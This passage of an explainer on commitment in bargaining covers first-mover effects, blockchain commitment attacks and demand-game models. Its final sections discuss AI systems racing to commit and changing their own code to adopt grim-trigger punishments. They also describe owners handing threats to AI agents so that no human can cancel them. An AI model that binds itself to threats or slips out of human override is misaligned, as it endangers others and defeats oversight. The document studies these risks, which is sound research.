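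In larger auctions, the scheme works if the highest valuations are not too far above the middle ones. The leader can also persuade the bidders with the highest valuations by guaranteeing them free places. If valuations are spread evenly at random, the scheme will almost certainly work in a large auction as long as there are less than 53 per cent more bidders than places. Risk-averse bidders would be harder to persuade, since they would give up a place they were sure to get for only a chance of one.

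The followers did well under bidder 3 because the leader had no use for the second place. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, describe a market in which the leader can take everything. In their example, a buyer walks past a row of ice-cream sellers, who stand for the operators that process trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. An ice cream is worth 100 to the buyer, who loses a tenth of the benefit by walking on to the next stall. Competition normally keeps the first seller's price down to 10, leaving the buyer with 90.

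Now the first seller commits to giving ice cream away if any other seller charges less than 100. A rival will sell nothing whether it cuts its price or charges 100. If all the rivals go along, the buyer can't find a lower price and pays the first seller 100. The first seller gains at least 90, the rivals gain nothing, and the buyer loses 90. The rivals and the buyer have no reason to comply, since they get nothing either way, but the first seller could give them one by sharing a tiny part of the profit. Landis and Schwartzbach thought that the blockchains of 2024 were too limited for this scheme and published it as a warning about more capable ones.

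In *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism*, Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in the rules of Ethereum, a large blockchain. Every 12 seconds, one participant proposes a block and a committee votes on it. Committee members earn part of their reward only if the next proposer includes their votes, so that proposer can commit to including only the votes of members who ignore the current block. If enough members comply, the proposer can displace that block and collect the income from its transactions.

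Sarenche and colleagues estimate that the leader gains about €170, or 56 per cent more than a normal block would pay, while the proposer of the displaced block loses out. A compliant voter gets only the usual reward. An individual voter never does better by refusing than by complying. But if enough others refuse, the attempt fails and complying pays nothing either, so there is also an equilibrium in which all the voters ignore the threat. A leader who will propose another block later can remove that equilibrium by threatening to leave out the refusers' future votes as well.

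The threat would not be credible without a commitment device. Proposers earn money for each correct vote they include, so a proposer would lose income by leaving votes out. To be believed, it would have to put up collateral worth more than that income and forfeit it if it went back on the threat. Sarenche and colleagues propose letting the whole next committee determine which votes arrived on time, so that no single proposer controls the reward, rather than restricting such commitments.

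### When it is better to wait

The empty contract guarantees that a leader does no worse than it would without the device, but not that it does better than the follower. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + q units when it charges p and its rival charges q. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one shop commits first, it charges about 4.29 and the other responds with about 4.07. The leader earns 32.1 and the follower 33.2. Both earn more than when they set prices at the same time, but each would prefer the other to commit first.

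In Chicken, a tough commitment makes the other driver back down. The leading shop's commitment is gentler, because a high price lets its rival charge a little less and win customers. When commitments work this way, neither side has any reason to hurry to commit first.

A leader may also give away information by committing. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) models two firms that choose how much to produce, each knowing something about demand that the other does not. The follower can learn what the leader knows from the leader's output. The leader therefore produces less to make demand look weak, but the follower expects this and still infers the truth. Gal-Or found that the follower does better than the leader in a wide range of cases. The empty contract may offer less protection here, since the follower could learn something even from a refusal to commit.

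### When the follower cannot see clearly

So far the follower has always seen the leader's commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the first mover's advantage vanishes if there is even a slight chance that the follower sees the commitment incorrectly.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game in which the leader chooses to be bold or modest, and the follower then yields or resists. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

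| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is bold | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is modest | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by yielding to a bold leader and resisting a modest one. If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader gets 4.80 by being bold and 3.20 by being modest, so it chooses to be bold.

Now suppose the follower sees a signal that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will be bold, it treats a signal of "modest" as a mistake and yields whatever the signal shows. But then the leader would rather be modest and collect 6.40, so the follower can't be certain of boldness. If the follower is certain that the leader will be modest, it treats a signal of "bold" as a mistake and always resists. The leader then does best by being modest. This is the only stable outcome in which neither side chooses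 at random, and it is also what would happen if the follower saw no signal.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the argument depends on leaving out random choices. In Huck and Müller's game with 1 per cent noise, there is another equilibrium in which the leader is bold 99 per cent of the time. The follower always yields to a bold signal, and yields to a modest one about 49 per cent of the time. Because the leader really is modest now and then, a modest signal is as likely to be true as false, and the follower has to take it seriously. The leader can expect about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. A third equilibrium lies close to Bagwell's outcome, but van Damme and Hurkens also developed a theory of how players choose among equilibria, and it selects the one that favours the leader.

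The experiment mostly supports their reply. Huck and Müller had 20 pairs of leaders and followers at each level of noise, and everyone played five rounds with changing partners. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of the 20 leaders were bold in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10 per cent noise, 7 were bold in the first round and 14 in the last. Bagwell's prediction looked plausible at first under high noise, but the leaders moved away from it as they gained experience.

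Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to games with several leaders and followers. Unless there are special coincidences among the payoffs, adding a little noise to what players observe leaves at least one equilibrium outcome of the game with perfect observation almost unchanged. With many players, though, that outcome may not be the one a particular leader wanted.

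Commitment can also lose its value when the follower must pay to see what the leader has done. A follower who is sure of the leader's choice won't pay to check, and the leader can then take advantage of not being watched. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leaves the players with the same payoffs as if the follower could not look at all. The value of commitment returns if the players are less than perfectly rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) studies contests in which the follower can choose how precise a signal to pay for, and finds an equilibrium with random choices that fully preserves the value of commitment.

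Smart contracts remove most of the noise that Bagwell's argument relies on, because the code is public and its owner can't secretly change it. The follower still has to read the code and understand what it will do, which could take a person a lot of effort if the program is long. An AI agent that can check a contract in seconds would be easier to influence with such a commitment.

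## What happens when both sides can commit?

The first side to commit has an advantage because the other side sees the commitment while it can still react. If A and B commit at the same time, each has to guess what the other will demand.

The simplest model of this situation is the *Nash demand game*, from the mathematician John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Two parties again divide 100 units, with both demands final and made at the same time. Demands of 50 and 50 are an equilibrium, since either party would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. Demands of 70 and 30, or 99 and 1, are equilibria for the same reason. It is also an equilibrium for both parties to demand all 100, because neither can gain by asking for less when the other demands everything.

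Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first rigorous treatment of Schelling's point that simultaneous commitments can clash. In his model, each party can announce a demand and try to commit to it. Each then learns how much it would lose by backing down, which may be more than any deal is worth, and decides whether to stand firm. According to Miettinen's *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (2022), Crawford showed that when losses that large are fairly unlikely, both parties make aggressive demands that clash if neither can back down.

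It may seem odd that weak devices should produce aggressive demands. A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose an attempt to commit binds a party completely with probability q and otherwise leaves it free. Two free parties split the units evenly, and a free party accepts whatever a bound one leaves. Both plan to commit to 50. If A demands 100 instead, it gets 100 when its own attempt binds and B's fails, 50 when its own attempt fails, and nothing when both bind. On average, that is

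100q(1 − q) + 50(1 − q),

which is more than 50 only if q is below one half. At q = 0.1, A can expect 54 by demanding everything. At q = 0.9 it can expect only 14, because B's modest commitment will probably stand in its way. A reliable device can therefore protect an even split, while an unreliable one invites the other side to gamble.

### Why both sides claim everything

Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008) showed that this protection disappears if committing has even a tiny cost. Suppose each attempt costs 1 unit and q is 0.9. If B commits to 50, A gets 50 whether or not it also commits to 50, so A stays flexible to save the unit. B can then expect 94 by demanding all 100. Against that demand, A can expect 5 by staying flexible and 8.5 by demanding everything too. Both parties end up demanding all 100 units, and each expects 8.5 instead of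 the 49 it would have had if both had committed to 50.

The general argument doesn't depend on where the parties start. It rules out bad choices one after another, assuming that if both attempts to commit fail, the parties get the division they would have reached without commitments, which here is 50–50.

Committing to 50 or less wastes A's money. If B is bound, a flexible A can take everything B leaves, and if B is free, A gets 50 without committing.

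Once such modest commitments are ruled out, every remaining commitment is for more than 50, so any two conflict. A demand for 60 is as likely to cause a conflict as a demand for 100 and brings less when it succeeds, so the only commitment worth making is to the whole 100.

Each party now chooses between claiming everything and staying flexible. If the other party is flexible, claiming everything raises the average payoff by 50q. If the other party also claims everything, the attempt helps only when the other's fails, so the average gain is 50q(1 − q). If both attempts bind, the party gets nothing, as it would have by staying flexible. Each party therefore claims everything, whatever it expects the other to do, as long as an attempt costs less than 50q(1 − q).

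Conflict follows whenever both attempts bind, which happens with probability q². Each party's average payoff is 50(1 − q²), minus the cost of its attempt.

| Chance that an attempt binds | Both bind (conflict) | Only one binds (it takes all 100) | Neither binds (50–50) | Each party's average, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% | 49.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 9.5 |

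Both parties would get 50 if neither tried to commit. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither tried. In Chicken, by contrast, a party that expects the other to insist on 70 would rather give way and keep 30. A party that faces a demand for everything would keep nothing by giving way.

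Equal access to a device of this kind doesn't preserve existing bargaining power. Suppose A and B would have divided the units 60–40 without commitments. With q = 0.5, A can expect 40 and B 35, before costs. With q = 0.9, A can expect 9.6 and B 9.4. Both lose, but A loses more, because its stronger position matters only when both attempts to commit fail.

Real disputes provide some indirect evidence. In a later version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, commitments lapse at random, so a strike should be about as likely to end in its tenth week as in its second. Models based on private information tend to predict either that disputes are short or that they become more likely to end the longer they last. Miettinen reports that Kiefer found a constant rate of settlement in American labour disputes, which fits the commitment model, and that Kessler found the rate did not rise over time in car-injury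 claims. But Fenn and Rickman found that it did rise in British health insurance claims, so commitment tactics may explain only some kinds of dispute.

### When commitments never fail

As q approaches 1, conflict becomes almost certain. But if q is exactly 1, one party may give way. If A knows that B's claim to everything will bind, A would gain nothing by making the same claim and would still bear the cost of the attempt, so A stays flexible and B takes all 100. The same is true with the parties reversed.

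In another equilibrium, each party chooses at random. If an attempt to commit costs 1 unit, each claims everything 98 per cent of the time, and they fight in about 96 per cent of negotiations. Each can expect just 1 unit. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) concludes that when commitments are irrevocable and cost little, the only alternative to a high risk of conflict is a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other.

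A device doesn't have to be perfect for this change to occur. One party can prefer to give way once an attempt costs more than 50q(1 − q). If an attempt costs 1 unit, that happens when q rises above about 0.98. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.97 would then increase the risk of conflict from 81 to 94 per cent, while raising it to 0.99 could eliminate conflict and leave one party with almost nothing.

Miettinen considers almost perfect commitment power to be as unlikely as perfect power. This fairly describes public pledges and instructions to delegates, which usually leave some excuse for backing down, but a smart contract comes closer to perfect commitment.

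### Weak devices and unequal shares

Most political commitments are far from perfect. On 15 May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no possibility of his government backing down to its creditors on pensions and labour issues. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement for an €86 billion rescue that broke almost all of his "red lines". In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks why negotiators make such pledges when hardly anyone believes they will keep them.

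In Tatur's model, each party proposes a division and can try to commit to it, but the attempt binds only with a small probability. If the proposals clash, a party that isn't bound can insist on its own proposal or compromise. If only one insists, it gets the division it proposed. If both compromise, they settle somewhere between the two proposals, and if both insist, they get nothing. Each knows that the other tried to commit but not whether the attempt worked.

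This gives both parties a reason to be moderate. If A asks for far more than B has offered, B may prefer to insist and risk that A is bound. Suppose A's device binds 2 per cent of the time and B's 1 per cent, and any compromise is midway between A's demand and B's offer. In equilibrium, A asks for about 67.3 units, B offers A 66, and they usually settle on 66.7. B could insist on keeping 34, but the 2 per cent chance of getting nothing cancels out the gain. A would face only a 1 per cent chance of getting nothing by insisting, so B has to offer it much more to make compromise attractive.

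With equal devices, they would have settled on 50–50. The better device reduces B's share by a third, even though both devices bind at the same time in only one of every 5,000 negotiations.

Tatur's general result uses the *Nash bargaining solution*, which Nash had proposed in 1950. This is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement outcomes. If A and B receive x and y, and disagreement would give them a and b, the solution maximises

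(x − a)(y − b).

If disagreement is worth nothing to either party, the solution is 50–50. If disagreement is worth 40 to A and 10 to B, agreement adds 50 units, and each party gets half of that, for totals of 65 and 35. These examples assume that the parties care only about their average number of units. A party that dislikes risk gets a smaller share, because the gains in the formula measure how much each party values what it receives.

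A weighted version raises the two gains to different powers:

(x − a)^k (y − b)^m.

A then gets a fraction k/(k + m) of the units that agreement adds. Tatur proves that as both binding probabilities shrink towards zero in a fixed ratio, the proposals converge on the weighted solution. If free parties settle at the midpoint, the weights are in the same ratio as the probabilities. A party whose device works twice as often as the other's therefore gets two thirds of the gains, whether the device works 2 per cent of the time or 0.002 per cent.

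If only one party has any chance of being bound, that party gets everything in the model, once Tatur excludes equilibria that would not survive small mistakes. So getting a first, weak device can shift the shares much more than improving it later.

Surprisingly, skill in haggling helps the other side. Suppose compromises usually end up closer to B's proposal than to A's. B then has less reason to insist, so A can safely ask for more, and in equilibrium A does better.

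Tatur also considers devices that penalize backing down instead of making it impossible. As long as a prohibitive penalty is sometimes possible, the shares in the main equilibrium depend on how often each party faces any penalty, and larger penalties often don't change them. Each party still prefers a device that binds more often, provided the other party can see which device it chose. If both double their chances of being bound, the shares hardly change, but the chance of conflict quadruples.

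Under Ellingsen and Miettinen's rules, the same 2 per cent and 1 per cent devices would give A about 50.5 and B about 49.5, before costs. The results differ from Tatur's because the models make different assumptions about what the parties do when their attempts to commit fail. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that the parties return to a fixed division, so a weak device has little effect on the average shares. In Tatur's model, the opening proposals still affect the compromise, which seems closer to what happens in many wage negotiations. In 2015 the German union IG Metall demanded a rise of 5.5 per cent in Baden-Württemberg, the employers offered 2.2 per cent, and the two sides settled on 3.4 per cent.

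### When today's deal becomes tomorrow's starting point

Parties that negotiate repeatedly must also consider the precedent they set. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two parties who divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or commit at a small cost, and commitments always bind. If both stay flexible, they repeat the division from the last period in which they agreed.

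If the parties could not influence this fallback division, each would either stay flexible or claim everything, just as in a single negotiation. But when each agreement sets the next fallback, a flexible party whose opponent claims everything gets nothing in the current period and starts the next from a division that gives it nothing. A party that has committed to half also gets nothing in the current period against such an opponent, but the resulting conflict leaves the old fallback in place.

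A modest commitment is now worth its cost, unlike in the single negotiation. Pei proves that if both parties are patient enough and the cost of committing is low enough, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half of the surplus in almost every period. Each still has to claim everything occasionally, because if neither ever did, staying flexible would be safe and both would again avoid the cost of committing. As patience grows and costs fall, these claims become so rare that they destroy almost none of the surplus.

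These equilibria don't rely on a threat to ruin future negotiations, since the parties waste very little even after an unequal agreement. But Pei shows only that such equilibria exist. The same game has others with much more conflict, so a long relationship makes restraint possible, but the parties still have to coordinate on it. In one example, the probability that the parties reach a precedent giving one side everything, and then both keep claiming everything, approaches 1 as they become more patient and commitment gets easier.

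### One veto among many parties

A deal between two parties always needs the consent of both, but larger groups can choose how many members must agree. This choice matters a great deal when members can commit. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, study groups in which each member tries to commit to a minimum share before every round of talks. Each attempt is free and has the same chance of success, and a successful commitment lasts for one round. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division. If too few members accept, the group tries again after a delay that makes any deal worth less.

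When agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium in which each member demands so much that a deal is possible only if at most one member's attempt to commit binds. With three members and attempts that bind half the time, the chance of agreement in each round is 50 per cent. If attempts bind 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 2.8 per cent. In that case, if each round of delay also reduces the value of the 100 units by a tenth, each member can expect about 7.5 units, compared with an average of 33.3 from an immediate agreement.

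There may also be an equilibrium in which the members commit to equal shares and agree at once. Miettinen and Vanberg show that in a group of n members an efficient equilibrium exists only if attempts bind with a probability of at least

((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)).

| Members | Minimum reliability for immediate agreement under unanimity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 27 | 97% |

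When attempts to commit often fail, a member can gain by asking for a little more than an equal share and hoping that at least one other member's attempt fails. At least one failure is more likely in a larger group, so each attempt has to be more reliable to discourage this gamble. A more reliable device therefore makes immediate agreement possible, as in the simplified version of Crawford's game. But it also makes the bad equilibrium worse, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the group will avoid that equilibrium.

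The problem disappears if the group can act without every member's consent, even if it needs all but one. The proposer then leaves out whoever demands the most, so members compete to ask for less, and the group agrees immediately. This supports a long-standing complaint in the European Union about unanimity, which the Commission said in 2019 had blocked key proposals for years.

Majority rule brings a different danger, because a member without a veto has no protection against a bad deal. Suppose three members are dividing 100 units and need only two votes, and delay again reduces the value by a tenth. The proposer offers 30 units to one other member, keeps 70 and gives the third nothing. Under unanimity without commitments, the split would be 40–30–30. Each member's average share is the same under both rules because each is equally likely to propose. Two parties cannot use majority rule as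 a remedy, because neither can replace the other with someone who asks for less.

### When does a more reliable device do harm?

Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction that conflict rises with q² assumes that neither party sees the other's attempt in time to respond. Miettinen describes later work by Li and by Chung and Wood in which one party sees the other's attempt before making its own. The first mover then leaves the second enough to make a counterclaim unattractive. If attempts are free and bind 90 per cent of the time, A can move first and demand about 94 units. B can expect 10 units by staying flexible and no more by claiming everything, so it doesn't make a counterclaim.

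| Both attempts bind 90% of the time | Conflict | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's attempt | 81% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| B sees A's attempt first | 0% | 90 | 10 |

Letting B see A's attempt saves 81 units on average, and A gets 80.5 of them. B needs to know exactly how much A is demanding, but not whether the attempt has worked. Miettinen adds that if B's view of the demand is slightly noisy, Bagwell's argument applies and the conflict returns. Van Damme and Hurkens's reply to Bagwell is a reason for some caution about that conclusion.

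The duration of commitments matters too. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2010) model parties who take turns making offers, with commitments that lapse after each round. The party making the offer has no use for a commitment. The responder commits to demanding the most that the other party would concede to avoid waiting for the next round, and they agree at once. If each round of delay reduces the value by a tenth and the talks can continue for many rounds, the first party to make an offer would get 52.6 units without commitments but 47.4 with them, so the advantage shifts to the responder.

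Finally, the q² result assumes that luck decides whether an attempt to commit succeeds. In contrast, *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) lets both parties learn how much each would lose by backing down after they have made incompatible demands. They then use this information to decide whether to back down, and disagreement becomes rarer or disappears.

A more reliable device is therefore most harmful when two parties can commit easily and irreversibly before they start talking, neither sees the other's attempt, and a failed attempt carries almost no penalty. It need not increase conflict if the second party can see the first's demand and respond, if the parties make offers in a fixed order and commitments lapse between offers, or if a group can proceed without its most demanding member. Patient parties who expect today's deal to set a precedent may also avoid conflict, provided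 they settle on an equilibrium with modest demands. But a device that causes no conflict can still give one side most of the gains, especially if that side commits first or its device binds more often than the other's.

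## Why might agents race to commit?

Most of the models so far fix when each party can commit. In practice, parties often choose when to commit and how much to find out first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this freedom can push them into committing too early. His forum post is mainly about future AI systems, but the reasoning applies to any agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to how their options came about.

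### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo calls such agents "cowards" because they give in to a credible threat even when someone created it only to exploit them. In the 100-unit game, B is a coward when it settles for 30 after learning that A has committed to demanding 70. He also calls them "bullies" because they will make such a demand whenever they expect the other side to give in without retaliating.

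A therefore gains by committing early enough for B to find out and adjust. A also has a reason to commit before learning what B has done, because A would settle for 30 if it learned that B was already bound to demand 70. B is in the same position, so both want to commit while they still know little about each other.

Agents are also most likely to make a mistake when they commit early. With more time, A might realise that its demand will probably clash with B's, or think of a better commitment. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh the value of further thought against that of speed, but he expects the pressure for speed to make them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a pot or let it grow. Both would gain by letting it grow for a long time, but each wants to grab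 it just before the other does. If they reason backwards from the last turn, the first player grabs the pot immediately.

The temptation to commit depends on what each party expects the other to do. Suppose A and B face the 100-unit version of Chicken again. Both would make the same demand, and each can either commit to it now or wait and stay flexible. A gains by committing only if B is likely enough to wait.

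| Demand | Left for a party that waits | A gains by committing if B's chance of waiting is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 80% |
| 70 | 30 | 60% |
| 90 | 10 | 20% |

When the demand is 90, A has little to lose by committing immediately, since waiting might leave it with only 10. When the demand is 60, committing immediately makes sense only if A is fairly sure B will wait. If A is certain B will commit immediately, A does better to wait, whatever the demand. So agents will race only if they think the other side may well be slower or more willing to yield.

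### Being first without being early

Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean first in the order in which the agents learn about each other, which can differ from chronological order. Suppose A binds itself on Monday and B on Friday. If B learns of A's commitment on Wednesday, A is first, and B adjusts before committing. If B hears nothing until Saturday, A's four-day lead gives it no advantage, and their demands clash as if they had committed simultaneously.

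An agent might even learn of another agent's commitment before it is made. If B can run a copy of A's program, B may discover on Monday that A will bind itself on Friday, and give way immediately. A then gets the advantage of committing first before it has done anything. This is one reason Kokotajlo thinks the pressure could be worse for AI systems than for people, who can often keep their thoughts to themselves. He adds that an agent in effect makes many commitments at once if it adopts an *updateless policy*, a plan chosen as best from an earlier standpoint and followed even after the agent learns facts that make it tempting to depart from the plan.

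### A war between two opponents of bullying

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems that are not trying to exploit anyone think for a while about game theory, then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to get. Many years later they meet, discover that their standards differ and end up in an all-out war.

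The two rules often agree, but it is easy to find cases where they don't. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, disagreement gives them nothing, and A has no use for more than 60 units. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. A could get at most 60 and B at most 100, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each 62.5 per cent of its maximum, which is 37.5 for A and 62.5 for B. If A has committed to the Nash rule and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A claims 50 and B claims 62.5, so each sees the other as a bully and is bound to punish it.

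If the agents swapped rules, A would claim 37.5 and B 50, and there would be no war. So agents with different ideas of fairness clash only if each favours a rule that suits it. People often favour such rules, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that models trained on human text and feedback may pick up human biases, which include self-serving judgements of fairness.

Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing such wars, though he doesn't claim they are the likely outcome. If an AI system shared human values but kept fighting systems with other values, we could end up wishing we had built one that cared only about paperclips.

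### Why AI systems might bind themselves more firmly

Costly fights and brutal threats are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not carry over to AI systems, because people are bad at committing themselves. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks us to imagine how badly things would have gone if she could have committed to doing it. An AI system might be able to make a drastic commitment by changing its own code. For example, it could adopt a "grim trigger", a policy of punishing an offender forever after a single offence.

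He also expects such commitments to be easier to believe, particularly if other agents can inspect the system or predict its behaviour. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than any human, so they would risk less by making threats. People, too, make brutal threats and get into damaging fights, especially where no authority can stop them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which cites Kokotajlo's argument, adds that some threats may be credible only if no human can cancel them. An owner who wants to make a believable threat then has a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent. The survey proposes keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, but it also describes a case in which this did not help. During the Iraq War in 2003, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system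 but chose to trust it.

The survey also warns that a few agents' commitments could trigger others and cascade through a large network. The companies that sell AI agents could join the race too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* predicts that many companies will offer many different assistants, and says this variety could allow an "arms race" in the commitments that assistants can make and carry out. Assistants that make firmer commitments might get better deals for their users, which would give other companies a reason to copy them.

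### What happens before the bargaining starts

Kokotajlo described his own claims as vaguely stated. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) gives a more detailed account of how AI systems might commit. DiGiovanni is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. His examples of what AI systems might bargain over include computing power, legal settlements and the rules for a successor they train together.

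In the model, each agent eventually commits to a *program*, a procedure that decides what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. A program can take the other agent's program into account. For example, A's program might demand all 100 units if it can prove that B's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least 50 and fight if B refuses. Bargaining begins at time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. They then either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and carry out their plans for disagreement.

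Much of the strategy comes before T, when an agent can commit to some limits on its future program, open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other agent's commitments, or prepare by thinking more or developing new abilities. The version of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* edited in July 2026 makes clear that T depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, not on an outside deadline.

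An agent can make a partial commitment and keep thinking about the rest, so its choice between committing and thinking is less stark than it seems in Kokotajlo's argument. It could delegate later decisions to a successor with a particular way of reasoning, or publish rules that require it to bargain impartially. Or suppose that today A rules out accepting less than 45 units and leaves everything else for later. If B does the same, they still have 10 units to discuss after they have thought more. But if each rules out accepting less than 55, they have already made agreement impossible, although neither has chosen a full program. Agents that make only partial commitments can therefore still race to set the limits.

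DiGiovanni also drops the assumption, used in most of the models in earlier sections, that the parties play a Nash equilibrium. Playing one generally requires accurate beliefs about the other side, which agents may lack when they can choose from a huge range of conditional programs. They might try to learn from each other's past decisions, but those decisions may have involved lower stakes, or other agents who reasoned differently. So even two sensible agents may choose programs that clash.

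In this simplified model, every commitment is fully credible, the agents have no private information of the kind Fearon described, and only two of them interact at a time. Broken promises and bluffs about strength therefore cannot be why they fail to agree.

### Sixty per cent each

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives a simple example of how such a failure could happen. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment, so that their demands total 120 per cent of the resource.

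Suppose verification takes 10 minutes and A commits at noon. B finds out at 12:10. If B commits between 11:50 and 12:10, neither sees the other's commitment in time. If B commits before 11:50, A sees it and settles for 40, and if B has not committed by 12:10, B settles for 40.

If each system commits at a random moment within the same hour unless it has already seen the other's commitment, shortening the delay before a commitment is seen helps a great deal.

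| Time needed to verify | Chance of a clash | Each side's average out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% | 12.5 |
| 10 minutes | 31% | 34.7 |
| 1 minute | 3% | 48.3 |

But these figures assume that the parties don't hurry. If both try to commit within the first six minutes, a one-minute delay produces the same 31 per cent risk as a ten-minute delay did over an hour. If both commit within the first minute, that same one-minute delay means they always clash. The risk depends on how long verification takes compared with the gap between the two commitments, and racing shrinks that gap. AI systems that can verify a commitment in a second may also be able to make one in a fraction of a second.

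Faster verification would not change the reward for being first either. Whoever commits first still gets 60 when there is no clash, and the other gets 40. Faster verification may even make committing quickly more attractive, because the commitment is more likely to reach the other side in time. Each system could instead promise to withdraw its demand if their demands clash, but it might worry that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

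With instant verification, parties could avoid accidental clashes of this kind if each checked for the other's commitment before making its own. But DiGiovanni claims that a party may prefer not to check.

### Choosing not to look

In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), a follow-up to his model, DiGiovanni imagines that A has registered its program on a trusted server, where B can read it. B could avoid a conflict by reading the program and choosing compatible demands. But A might have written the program to demand more if B reads it first, because A thinks an agent that reads it is probably planning to adapt and will therefore probably accept less.

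Suppose B thinks A has one of two programs. The first demands 70 if B has looked at it and 50 if B hasn't, while the second always demands 70. If B looks, either program demands 70 and B settles for 30. If B commits to 50 without looking, it gets 50 from the first program and nothing from the second. B therefore does better on average by not looking if it thinks the first program is more than 60 per cent likely. At 80 per cent, B can expect 40 instead of 30, but with a 20 per cent risk of conflict.

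A could get the same result without such a clause by watching the server and locking in a high demand as soon as B looks. Letting B look in secret would not fully solve the problem, because A can demand 70 from the start if it expects B to look.

An agent may also want to avoid learning about another agent's commitments while it prepares its own. DiGiovanni describes a case in which agent A would like to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove to agent B that it will. In the meantime, B might commit to a high demand, but only if it expects A to learn of the demand and give in. A can try to remove this incentive by closing its information channel until its program is ready. B has to know that the channel is closed, since otherwise it may make the demand anyway. If B closes its channel for the same reason, both may commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

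People can learn this tactic too. Poulsen and Roos (2010) ran a laboratory version of the demand game in which one player made a demand and the other then responded. Before the game, the responder could commit not to see the demand. A responder who sees a demand for 90 has a good reason to accept 10, but the proposer can't use a high demand to pressure a responder who will never see it. Participants learned that avoiding the information was the best strategy, but only after substantial time. Moving earlier in time made little difference in itself, which fits Kokotajlo's view that the order of learning matters more.

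The usual advice to make commitments easier to see is therefore incomplete. Bagwell's follower might see the commitment incorrectly, but here the follower may refuse to look. Better verification prevents conflict only if the parties have a reason to look before they commit, or if someone can make them look. DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether an agent can force another to verify its commitment.

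### Would a reputation stop the race?

Kokotajlo agrees that in everyday life, giving in to a bully invites more bullying, so even a purely calculating child would not hand over lunch money if others would hear about it. He thinks reputation usually prevents these problems when the stakes are low. It may fail when a single threat is terrible enough to outweigh any later benefit of having resisted, or when an agent doesn't expect to meet others who would exploit its weakness. He also points to the folk theorem, a game theory result implying that repeated dealings between patient players can sustain very unequal divisions as well as equal ones.

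*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is more hopeful about reputation. It suggests giving AI agents unique identifiers so that others can check their records, as buyers check sellers' records in online marketplaces. An agent could use such a system to build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to absorb the losses from carrying them out and avoid being punished for them later. This may often be harder than building a reputation for keeping promises.

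DiGiovanni's model doesn't explicitly include the effects of reputation, so it can't settle the matter. The case for expecting a race is probably weakest for AI agents that trade with many partners every day, and strongest for two powerful systems that meet once over something very valuable.

### Would capable agents avoid the trap?

A more basic objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and refuse to race. If a human reader can see that the two opponents of bullying are heading for disaster, a more capable AI system should see it too. Kokotajlo answers that agents may commit early, before they are wise enough to notice every problem. Another version of the objection holds that a system gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but doesn't want to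 rely on it.

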